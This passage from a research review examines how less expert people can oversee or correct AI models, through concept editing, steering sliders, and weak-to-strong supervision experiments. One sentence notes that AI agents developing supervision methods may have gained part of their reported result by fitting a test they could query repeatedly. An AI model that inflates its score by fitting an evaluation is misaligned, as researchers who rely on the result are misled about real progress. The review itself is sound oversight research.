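Someone editing concepts would probably miss a model's reliance on background blur to identify melanoma, because a concept list for melanoma is unlikely to include "blur". A dermatologist's knowledge of moles would not help much. The person most likely to suspect the problem might be a technician who knows that one clinic's camera blurs the background and that the clinic sees most of the serious cases.

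*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown false clues. It proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation do this. This measure can show whether an explanation contains the necessary information, but an overseer still has to notice that information and draw the right conclusion.

### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

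None of these experiments compared people who knew a subject with people who didn't. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, instead compared two tasks, one of which people think they know more about. Participants in their randomized experiments used AI advice to predict either whether a defendant would reoffend or what type of forest grew on a piece of land. The researchers tested four common types of explanation on both tasks.

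This design avoids the need to recruit specialists, but the tasks differ in ways other than familiarity, and people who think they understand crime may be wrong. The experiments also examined whether explanations helped people understand the model, recognise its uncertainty and trust it appropriately. Someone could do all three and still not know which concept to remove.

Explanations don't reliably improve decisions either. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) compared people who worked alone, with an AI's predictions, or with both predictions and explanations. The predictions tended to make decisions more accurate, but there was no conclusive evidence that the explanations improved accuracy further. Those participants could only accept or reject advice. Explanations may be more useful to people who can use them to change the model, as the participants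 who edited words did.

### Practitioners who repaired single predictions

A more recent tool combines explanations with steering. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, in *From Attribution to Action*, interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers as they used it to investigate the image-text model CLIP. The tool ranked internal features by their influence on a prediction and gave each one a label and example images. A slider changed the strength of a feature from *a* to

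*a*′ = *a*(1 + *m*),

where *m* runs from −1, which removes the feature, to 1, which doubles it.

In the first task, words written on an image misled the model into, for example, classifying a banana as a zebra. The second task concerned gender bias. For one picture of a female doctor, the model gave "nurse" a 53% probability and "doctor" 42%. Removing a feature labelled "woman" raised "doctor" to 85%.

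All eight participants corrected the predictions in both tasks, after an average of 2.1 attempts on the first and 1.5 on the second. Seven had never used steering before, and only one correctly understood what the slider did. Several thought it changed the model's weights. One participant corrected the first problem by trying different features, without having recognised it. Such corrections evidently don't require an accurate understanding of how the tool works.

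However, the tasks were easy. The correct answer was on the screen, the causes were visible in the images, and each repair affected only one prediction. An overseer who can see the right answer can keep moving sliders until the model gives it, even if she changes the wrong feature. The volunteers who removed concepts from image models had no such help. As Labarta and colleagues acknowledge, a perfect success rate can't show how well the tool would work on subtler faults. One participant asked for a problem they couldn't solve by looking at the picture.

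The participants' knowledge of machine learning showed more in their concerns. Three worried that changing one feature might affect others, and three pointed out that correcting one image doesn't prove the same change would help elsewhere. One suggested displaying a score for the whole model, so that users could weigh a local repair against its wider effects. Removing "woman" may correct the answer for one image of a doctor, but removing it for every image could make the model worse at finding pictures of women. People without this background might not think of such risks, though the study had no lay group for comparison.

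Labarta and colleagues also describe a model that misclassified an image of a melanoma after someone added the word "regular" to it. Removing a feature that responded to text restored the correct diagnosis. A lay person could make this repair because writing is obviously not part of a mole. But they could not judge whether a feature for atypical pigment networks should influence the diagnosis as much as it did. The expertise an overseer needs therefore depends on the fault as well as the subject.

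### Easier editing and better results

Six of the eight practitioners said they trusted the explanations because they had seen the model respond to their changes. That is a better reason for trust than finding the explanations plausible, but they had tested the tool on only four images. A tool can also make editing faster and more pleasant without improving the results.

Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, measured users' speed and experience. Their tool helps people revise a text written by a language model. It generates 30 versions of the text, finds the main ways the model's activations vary between them, and turns up to three of these into sliders with names such as "Formality" or "Vividness". Sixteen people revised the same five texts with the sliders and by typing instructions, and half used the sliders first.

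| Result | Typed instructions | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Mental demand (median, 1 to 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Frustration (median, 1 to 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Own success (median, 1 to 7) | 6 | 6 |

Only the first row measures performance, and everyone was faster with the sliders. The other rows are the participants' own ratings. No independent reader compared the finished texts, so the study doesn't show whether the sliders produced better writing. Participants may have been faster partly because they had at most three ready-made sliders to try and stopped when they were satisfied. Nine said the sliders gave them more control, and seven said typing did. They split evenly on which method they would use for their own writing.

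The most relevant finding for rough specifications is that people could recognise a useful concept without being able to name it. All 16 said the sliders offered changes they wanted, but 15 said they would not have thought to ask for them. One person wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable but couldn't describe the idea, then found a slider called "Dissonance" and liked it. But a suggestion can also create a preference, so these answers don't prove that the final text was closer to what the person first intended.

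The participants needed little domain expertise because each was the best judge of what they wanted. However, all had experience writing prompts, and 13 used AI writing tools daily. They were lukewarm about whether each slider changed only what its label described, and 13 used a view that highlighted the differences between versions. Comparing versions this way is practical for finding side effects in a short text, but it would be much less useful for an edit to a whole model, where the side effects may appear in texts that the overseer never reads.

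Like ease, users' trust is a poor guide to whether a model has improved. In a study covered by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2020) found that explanations of a poor model reduced people's trust, and that letting them give feedback restored it. But Honeycutt and colleagues (2020) found that giving feedback lowered people's trust and their estimate of the system's accuracy, whether or not the system had improved.

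## Weak supervisors training stronger models

An overseer can also influence a more capable model without editing it, by labelling examples for it to train on. The trained model often becomes more accurate than its labels, so an overseer can be useful without being as good as the model. This works best when the model already represents what the labels describe, and when the overseer's mistakes don't follow a pattern that the model can learn. Most of the evidence comes from experiments where small models stand in for human overseers, and they usually label answers, not concepts.

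### A small model as the teacher

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) examines how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, using a small language model in place of the person. The researchers trained the small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to estimate its ceiling, the best it could do.

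They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 5 of the 20 points in the gap, a score of 25%. A score of 0% means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and 100% means that the supervisor's mistakes did not lower the student's accuracy.

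The models came from the GPT-4 family. The largest used about ten million times as much computation as the smallest in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The tasks were chess puzzles, 22 language benchmarks turned into two-way choices, and reward modelling, which means predicting which chatbot answer people will prefer.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | With the best method tested |
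|---|---|---|
| Language | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student, up from about 25% |
| Chess | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Higher, after training through two models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | 30–40%, after extra training on chatbot text and stopping at the best moment |

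The reward-modelling figure of 30–40% is not achievable in practice, because the researchers needed correct labels to find the best moment to stop.

Ordinary training pulls each of the student's predictions towards the supervisor's label. Burns and colleagues got the improvement on language tasks by adding a term that also pulls the prediction towards the student's own best guess. If the supervisor labels a film review negative and the student leans towards positive, the two pulls partly cancel out, and the student is less likely to copy a mistake. This is similar to weighing an overseer's correction against the model's own estimate instead of accepting it outright. The term slightly harmed smaller students, probably because their own guesses were less reliable.

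Later methods have recovered much more of the gap in some settings. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, then developed their own methods over five days at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so part of this gain may come from fitting that test.

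The agents' best method also worked for checking solutions to maths and coding problems, and another of their methods worked for maths but not for coding. One of the top methods improved the result by only half a point, which was within the noise, when the researchers tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.0. The model's preferences between the answers, at least as the researchers measured them, were too weak to correct the labels.

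### Labels that point to existing knowledge

Burns and colleagues think weak labels work because the stronger model doesn't have to learn anything new from them. A model trained on many reviews can already distinguish praise from complaint. The labels only have to indicate that the task is to classify sentiment, and they can do this even if many are wrong.

To test this, the researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers that look for an answer along one direction in a model's activations. On a selection of the language tasks, probes trained on correct labels were right 72% of the time, while a student fully trained on correct labels was right 82% of the time. When the researchers trained the student on weak labels first and then fitted a new probe using correct labels, the probe was right 78% of the time. Training on flawed labels had evidently made the correct answers easier to find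 in the student's activations. This is encouraging for steering, which also relies on a concept having a clear direction.

The students may have seen similar questions and answers in pre-training, so Burns and colleagues repeated the experiment with image models that had learned from photographs without any labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older network that identified 56.6% of the images correctly. Both students did better than AlexNet when trained on its labels. One reached 60.7%, compared with 63.7% when trained on correct labels, and a stronger one reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9%.

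A stronger model needs enough pre-training before it can surpass a weak supervisor. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of saved versions of language models from different stages of pre-training. Early versions failed to surpass their supervisors, and later ones began to do so fairly abruptly. Success also tended to be greater in models that represented high-level concepts as directions in their activations. In a simplified mathematical setting, the researchers proved that a student without pre-training can fail even with correct labels. A student that starts close enough to the right direction improves at first, then stalls at a level set by the supervisor's bias.

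*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proved a related result for small networks. The student starts with its search for the right feature roughly narrowed to a region of *s* dimensions, but it still has to find the correct direction within that region. It can do this with about *s*<sup>3/2</sup> examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 100 dimensions, this is on the order of 1,000 examples, even if the full input has a million dimensions. However, the proof requires the supervisor to be nearly right about the task, so it applies better to a supervisor with narrow but sound knowledge than to one who is often mistaken.

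One method that the AI agents devised for Wen and colleagues searches the student's activations for a direction that separates better answers from worse ones, requiring only that the preference reverse when two answers swap places. This search can find a suitable direction but doesn't show which end means "better", so the program picks the end that agrees with most of the weak labels. If the direction were perfect and the supervisor's mistakes were independent, 100 labels from a supervisor who is right 60% of the time would identify the correct end about 97% of the time. The full method recovered 93% of the gap, though it also used the weak labels to select and weight training examples.

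### A specification of two words

The supervisor can be much cruder than a language model. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) used a rule that labelled a film review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise left it unlabelled. The student was a simple classifier that received a pre-trained language model's representation of each review. The table shows the student's worst result in five training runs.

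| Reviews | Rule's error rate | Student's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, labelled by the rule | 11% | 4% |
| Positive, labelled by the rule | 33% | 35% |
| Negative, left blank | no label | 16% |
| Positive, left blank | no label | 29% |

The student corrected many of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but was no better than the rule on positive ones. It also did much better than guessing on reviews the rule had left unlabeled.

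Lang and colleagues explain these effects by looking at the examples around each mistake. Suppose a positive review praises an actor for playing a "horrible" villain, so the rule labels it negative. A paraphrase might call the performance "incredible" and receive the correct label. If the student treats paraphrases alike, it can't copy the first label without contradicting the second. For a student that always treats them alike, the researchers proved that, under certain conditions, its error rate on the labelled examples in a category is at most

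*d* + α(1 − 1.5*c*).

Here *d* is how often the student disagrees with the labels, α is the share of labels that are wrong, and *c* measures how well the correct labels surround the wrong ones. If *c* is 0.8, any large enough group containing half of the correctly labelled examples must have neighbours among at least 40% of the mislabelled ones. With *d* = 0.15, α = 0.2 and *c* = 0.8, the student's error rate is at most 0.15 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.2) = 0.11, compared with 0.2 for the labels.

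The same coarse rule can be useful for training one model and almost worthless for another. A program that only counted words could match the labels perfectly by looking for "incredible" and "horrible", but it would learn nothing about reviews that contain neither word.

### Why disagreement can be a good sign

After training on weak labels, a student usually still disagrees with some of them. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that, for predictions scored by squared error,

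student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement,

where the disagreement is the average squared difference between their predictions. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15.

The proof is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. A student can express only certain functions, and training selects the one closest to the supervisor's predictions. If the student can also express the true function, its predictions must be closer to the truth than the supervisor's. If the student can copy the supervisor exactly, their predictions won't disagree, so the student will be no more accurate.

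The theorem could be useful in practice because a team can measure disagreement without any correct labels. But it assumes that the student can express the true answer, and that it can also express any mixture of two functions it can express. The second condition holds if training changes only a final linear layer. If the first fails, disagreement might mean only that the student can't represent the concept. For instance, a model with no good representation of streaks may disagree with a dermatologist's labels because the model is wrong. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, which includes yes-or-no labels, under similar conditions.

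### Mistakes that follow a pattern

The kind of mistakes a supervisor makes can matter as much as the number. Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of mistakes. When the mistakes were random, students became substantially more accurate than their labels. In another test, the supervisor used some of the same internal features as the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers and barely improved on them.

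In the most extreme test, each question included the supervisor's answer, so the student could copy it. Average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%, or from about 80% to 4.6% with the term that encourages disagreement.

Students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes in the main experiments, agreeing with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to fit the mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have increased recovery by 15 percentage points. More labels can make this problem worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments in which adding labels from the weaker model eventually removed the student's advantage.

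Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warned that this may not hold when the supervisors are people. Language models learn from human writing and may become very good at predicting what a person would say, even when that person is wrong.

This is a serious problem for concepts with both an everyday and a technical meaning. Suppose that 20 of 100 moles have clinical streaks and another 30 have dark lines that a lay person would also call streaks. A lay supervisor labels all 100 moles using the everyday meaning and makes five random mistakes. The everyday concept then matches 95 of the labels, while the clinical concept matches at most 75. A student that represents both concepts will probably learn to use the everyday one. It may correct the five random mistakes, but it will repeat the supervisor's systematic mistake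 of labeling the 30 moles with dark lines as having streaks.

Supervisors can also pick up a bias from the cases they have seen. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, give the example of a supervisor that may tell cows from camels by the background, because cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts. They varied the share of unusual cases, such as a cow in a desert, in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labelled for the student. In a simplified mathematical setting, the student always surpassed its supervisor if the two shares were equal and there were enough labels. If the shares differed, the student could fail to surpass its supervisor even with unlimited labels, and its gain over the supervisor tended to shrink as the difference grew.

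In a medical version, a supervisor might learn at one clinic and then label images from another with a very different mix of patients. The student could inherit her bias even if she had labelled thousands of images. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by retraining the student on the cases where it was most confident. This consistently improved results across ten pairs of models without anyone having to identify the unusual cases.

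### Labelling only the easy cases

A non-expert might avoid mistakes by labelling only the cases she feels sure about. Burns and colleagues tested something similar by keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each category on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. A moderately accurate supervisor may therefore gain little by discarding so many labels.

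The researchers also trained models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles, to simulate a supervisor who is reliable but can solve only simple positions. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than the training puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before this training, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well on the full test.

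If the chess puzzle results carry over to medical images, laypeople's labels for obvious streaks could help a model with slightly less obvious ones, but the borderline cases, where a clinic most needs help, would still require expert labels. If the supervisor has misunderstood the concept, her confidence is also a poor guide to which cases are easy, because she will be sure about many that she gets wrong.

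### Wider gaps and different knowledge

Weak supervision often becomes less effective as the gap in ability between student and supervisor grows. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) trained versions of AlexNet to different levels of accuracy and used each to supervise the same strong image model. The student recovered a large share of the gap between its supervisor's accuracy and its own ceiling when that gap was small, and a steadily smaller share as the supervisor got worse. Using a different method, *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) also found larger improvements when the weak and strong language models were closer in size.

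The pattern isn't universal. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students recovered less of the gap on chess but more on the language tasks. The stronger of their two image students was more accurate than the weaker one, even though it recovered only 41.5% of its gap and the weaker one recovered 57.8% of its own. A team choosing a model would care more about its accuracy than about the share recovered.

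Liu and Alahi reduced the problem by replacing one general supervisor with several specialists, each trained on part of the subject. For each image, they used the specialist whose answer was closest to the student model's current prediction, and discarded labels that looked unreliable. This method did more than 15% better than a single generalist. Several people who each know a small area well might be useful in the same way. Choosing one specialist differs from taking a vote, where the majority can outvote the one person who knows the answer.

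What the supervisor knows may matter as much as how much she knows. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' answers were after allowing for chance:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly will agree on 82% of the questions if their mistakes are independent. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5.

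Goel and colleagues tested 12 pairs of models on 15 of the language tasks. Students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85. Accounting for differences in accuracy weakened the correlation to −0.35. On average, the students were right 75.1% of the time before training and 82.5% afterwards. Their supervisors, which had already trained on the tasks, were right 79.2% of the time. Students trained on correct labels were right 86.3% of the time.

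Goel and colleagues also looked at cases where a supervisor was right but a student trained on correct labels was wrong. The weakly supervised student got 42.2% of these right. They concluded that supervisors can pass on knowledge the student lacks, as well as bring out what it already has. Some of these successes may instead come from chance differences between training runs.

This is another reason to value supervisors whose knowledge differs from the model's. Using one AI model to supervise another may also become less helpful over time. Goel and colleagues studied 130 language models and found that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes.

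A better-prepared student may also need less supervision. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studied models learning to reason from very few examples, from unreliable feedback or from signals they generated themselves. Models whose written reasoning already supported their answers before this training learned general skills, while others quickly memorised the training problems. A 3-billion-parameter model that had failed in all three settings learned in each of them after further pre-training on the subject and training on worked reasoning.

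### People in place of small models

A small model's mistakes may not resemble a person's, so Burns and colleagues suggested checking their results with third-grade schoolchildren as supervisors. Their experiment resembles an earlier proposal called "sandwiching", which tests whether people who know less than a model about a subject can get expert-quality work from it. Experts who know more than the model provide the standard.

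Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested a simple version of this problem in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They gave people difficult questions, including specialist exam questions, and an unreliable AI assistant to chat with. People who used the assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people without it, so access to a flawed model made up for some of their missing expertise.

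The participants used the model to answer questions and did not train or edit it. They could also ask for explanations and look for contradictions, which a person labelling thousands of examples may not have time to do. If people like them later labelled training data, any mistakes they had accepted from the model would enter the labels. A student model similar to the first might learn those mistakes especially easily.

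Most tests with models have also used simple tasks, such as two-way classification, as Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*. They trained a stronger model on a weaker one's sequences of actions in interactive tasks, including failed attempts, and found substantial improvements in reasoning and decision-making. A weak supervisor can therefore contribute more than labels, and even its failed attempts can be useful.

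### From answers to concepts

A label such as "malignant" gives an answer but doesn't identify the concepts that support it. A student model could surpass its supervisor at detecting melanoma and still have no "streaks" value that an overseer could inspect or correct. The distinction between answers and concepts matters less in language, where sentiment, for instance, can be both the answer to a benchmark question and a concept that someone wants to steer. The results with linear probes therefore offer some support for using rough labels to find broad concepts that a model already represents.

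The earlier experiments with flipped concept labels on the CUB bird photographs allow a rough comparison. If we treat labels with 20% flipped as a supervisor with 80% accuracy, the model recovered about 70% of the gap in concept accuracy. But it identified far fewer species than a cleanly trained model, so the share of the gap recovered can be misleading for concepts. The label errors were also random, which is the easiest kind for a student model to correct.

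Some methods learn concepts without concept labels, using the task labels as weak supervision instead (*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, 2025). The label "crow", for example, gives indirect information about wing colour. This saves a lot of labelling work but, according to the survey, reduces trust in the concepts. An overseer would have to work out what each concept means before she could safely correct it.

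Other researchers train models with fewer concept labels. *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual reasoning* (2026) reports 73.4% concept accuracy on a set of skin-lesion images with 15% supervision. Using fewer labels could make expert labelling much cheaper, but this result doesn't show that less knowledgeable people could supply the labels.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* includes a test with concept labels that are both noisy and scarce. The labels come from the image-text model CLIP, and the hardest case keeps only 3% of them. However, the simulated user who later corrects the concepts still supplies true values. A more realistic test would have lay people and dermatologists label the same moles for streaks, train one model on each group's labels, and compare both with a separate panel of experts. Both groups would also correct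 both models, since a model that has learned the everyday meaning of "streaks" might respond badly to a dermatologist's corrections.
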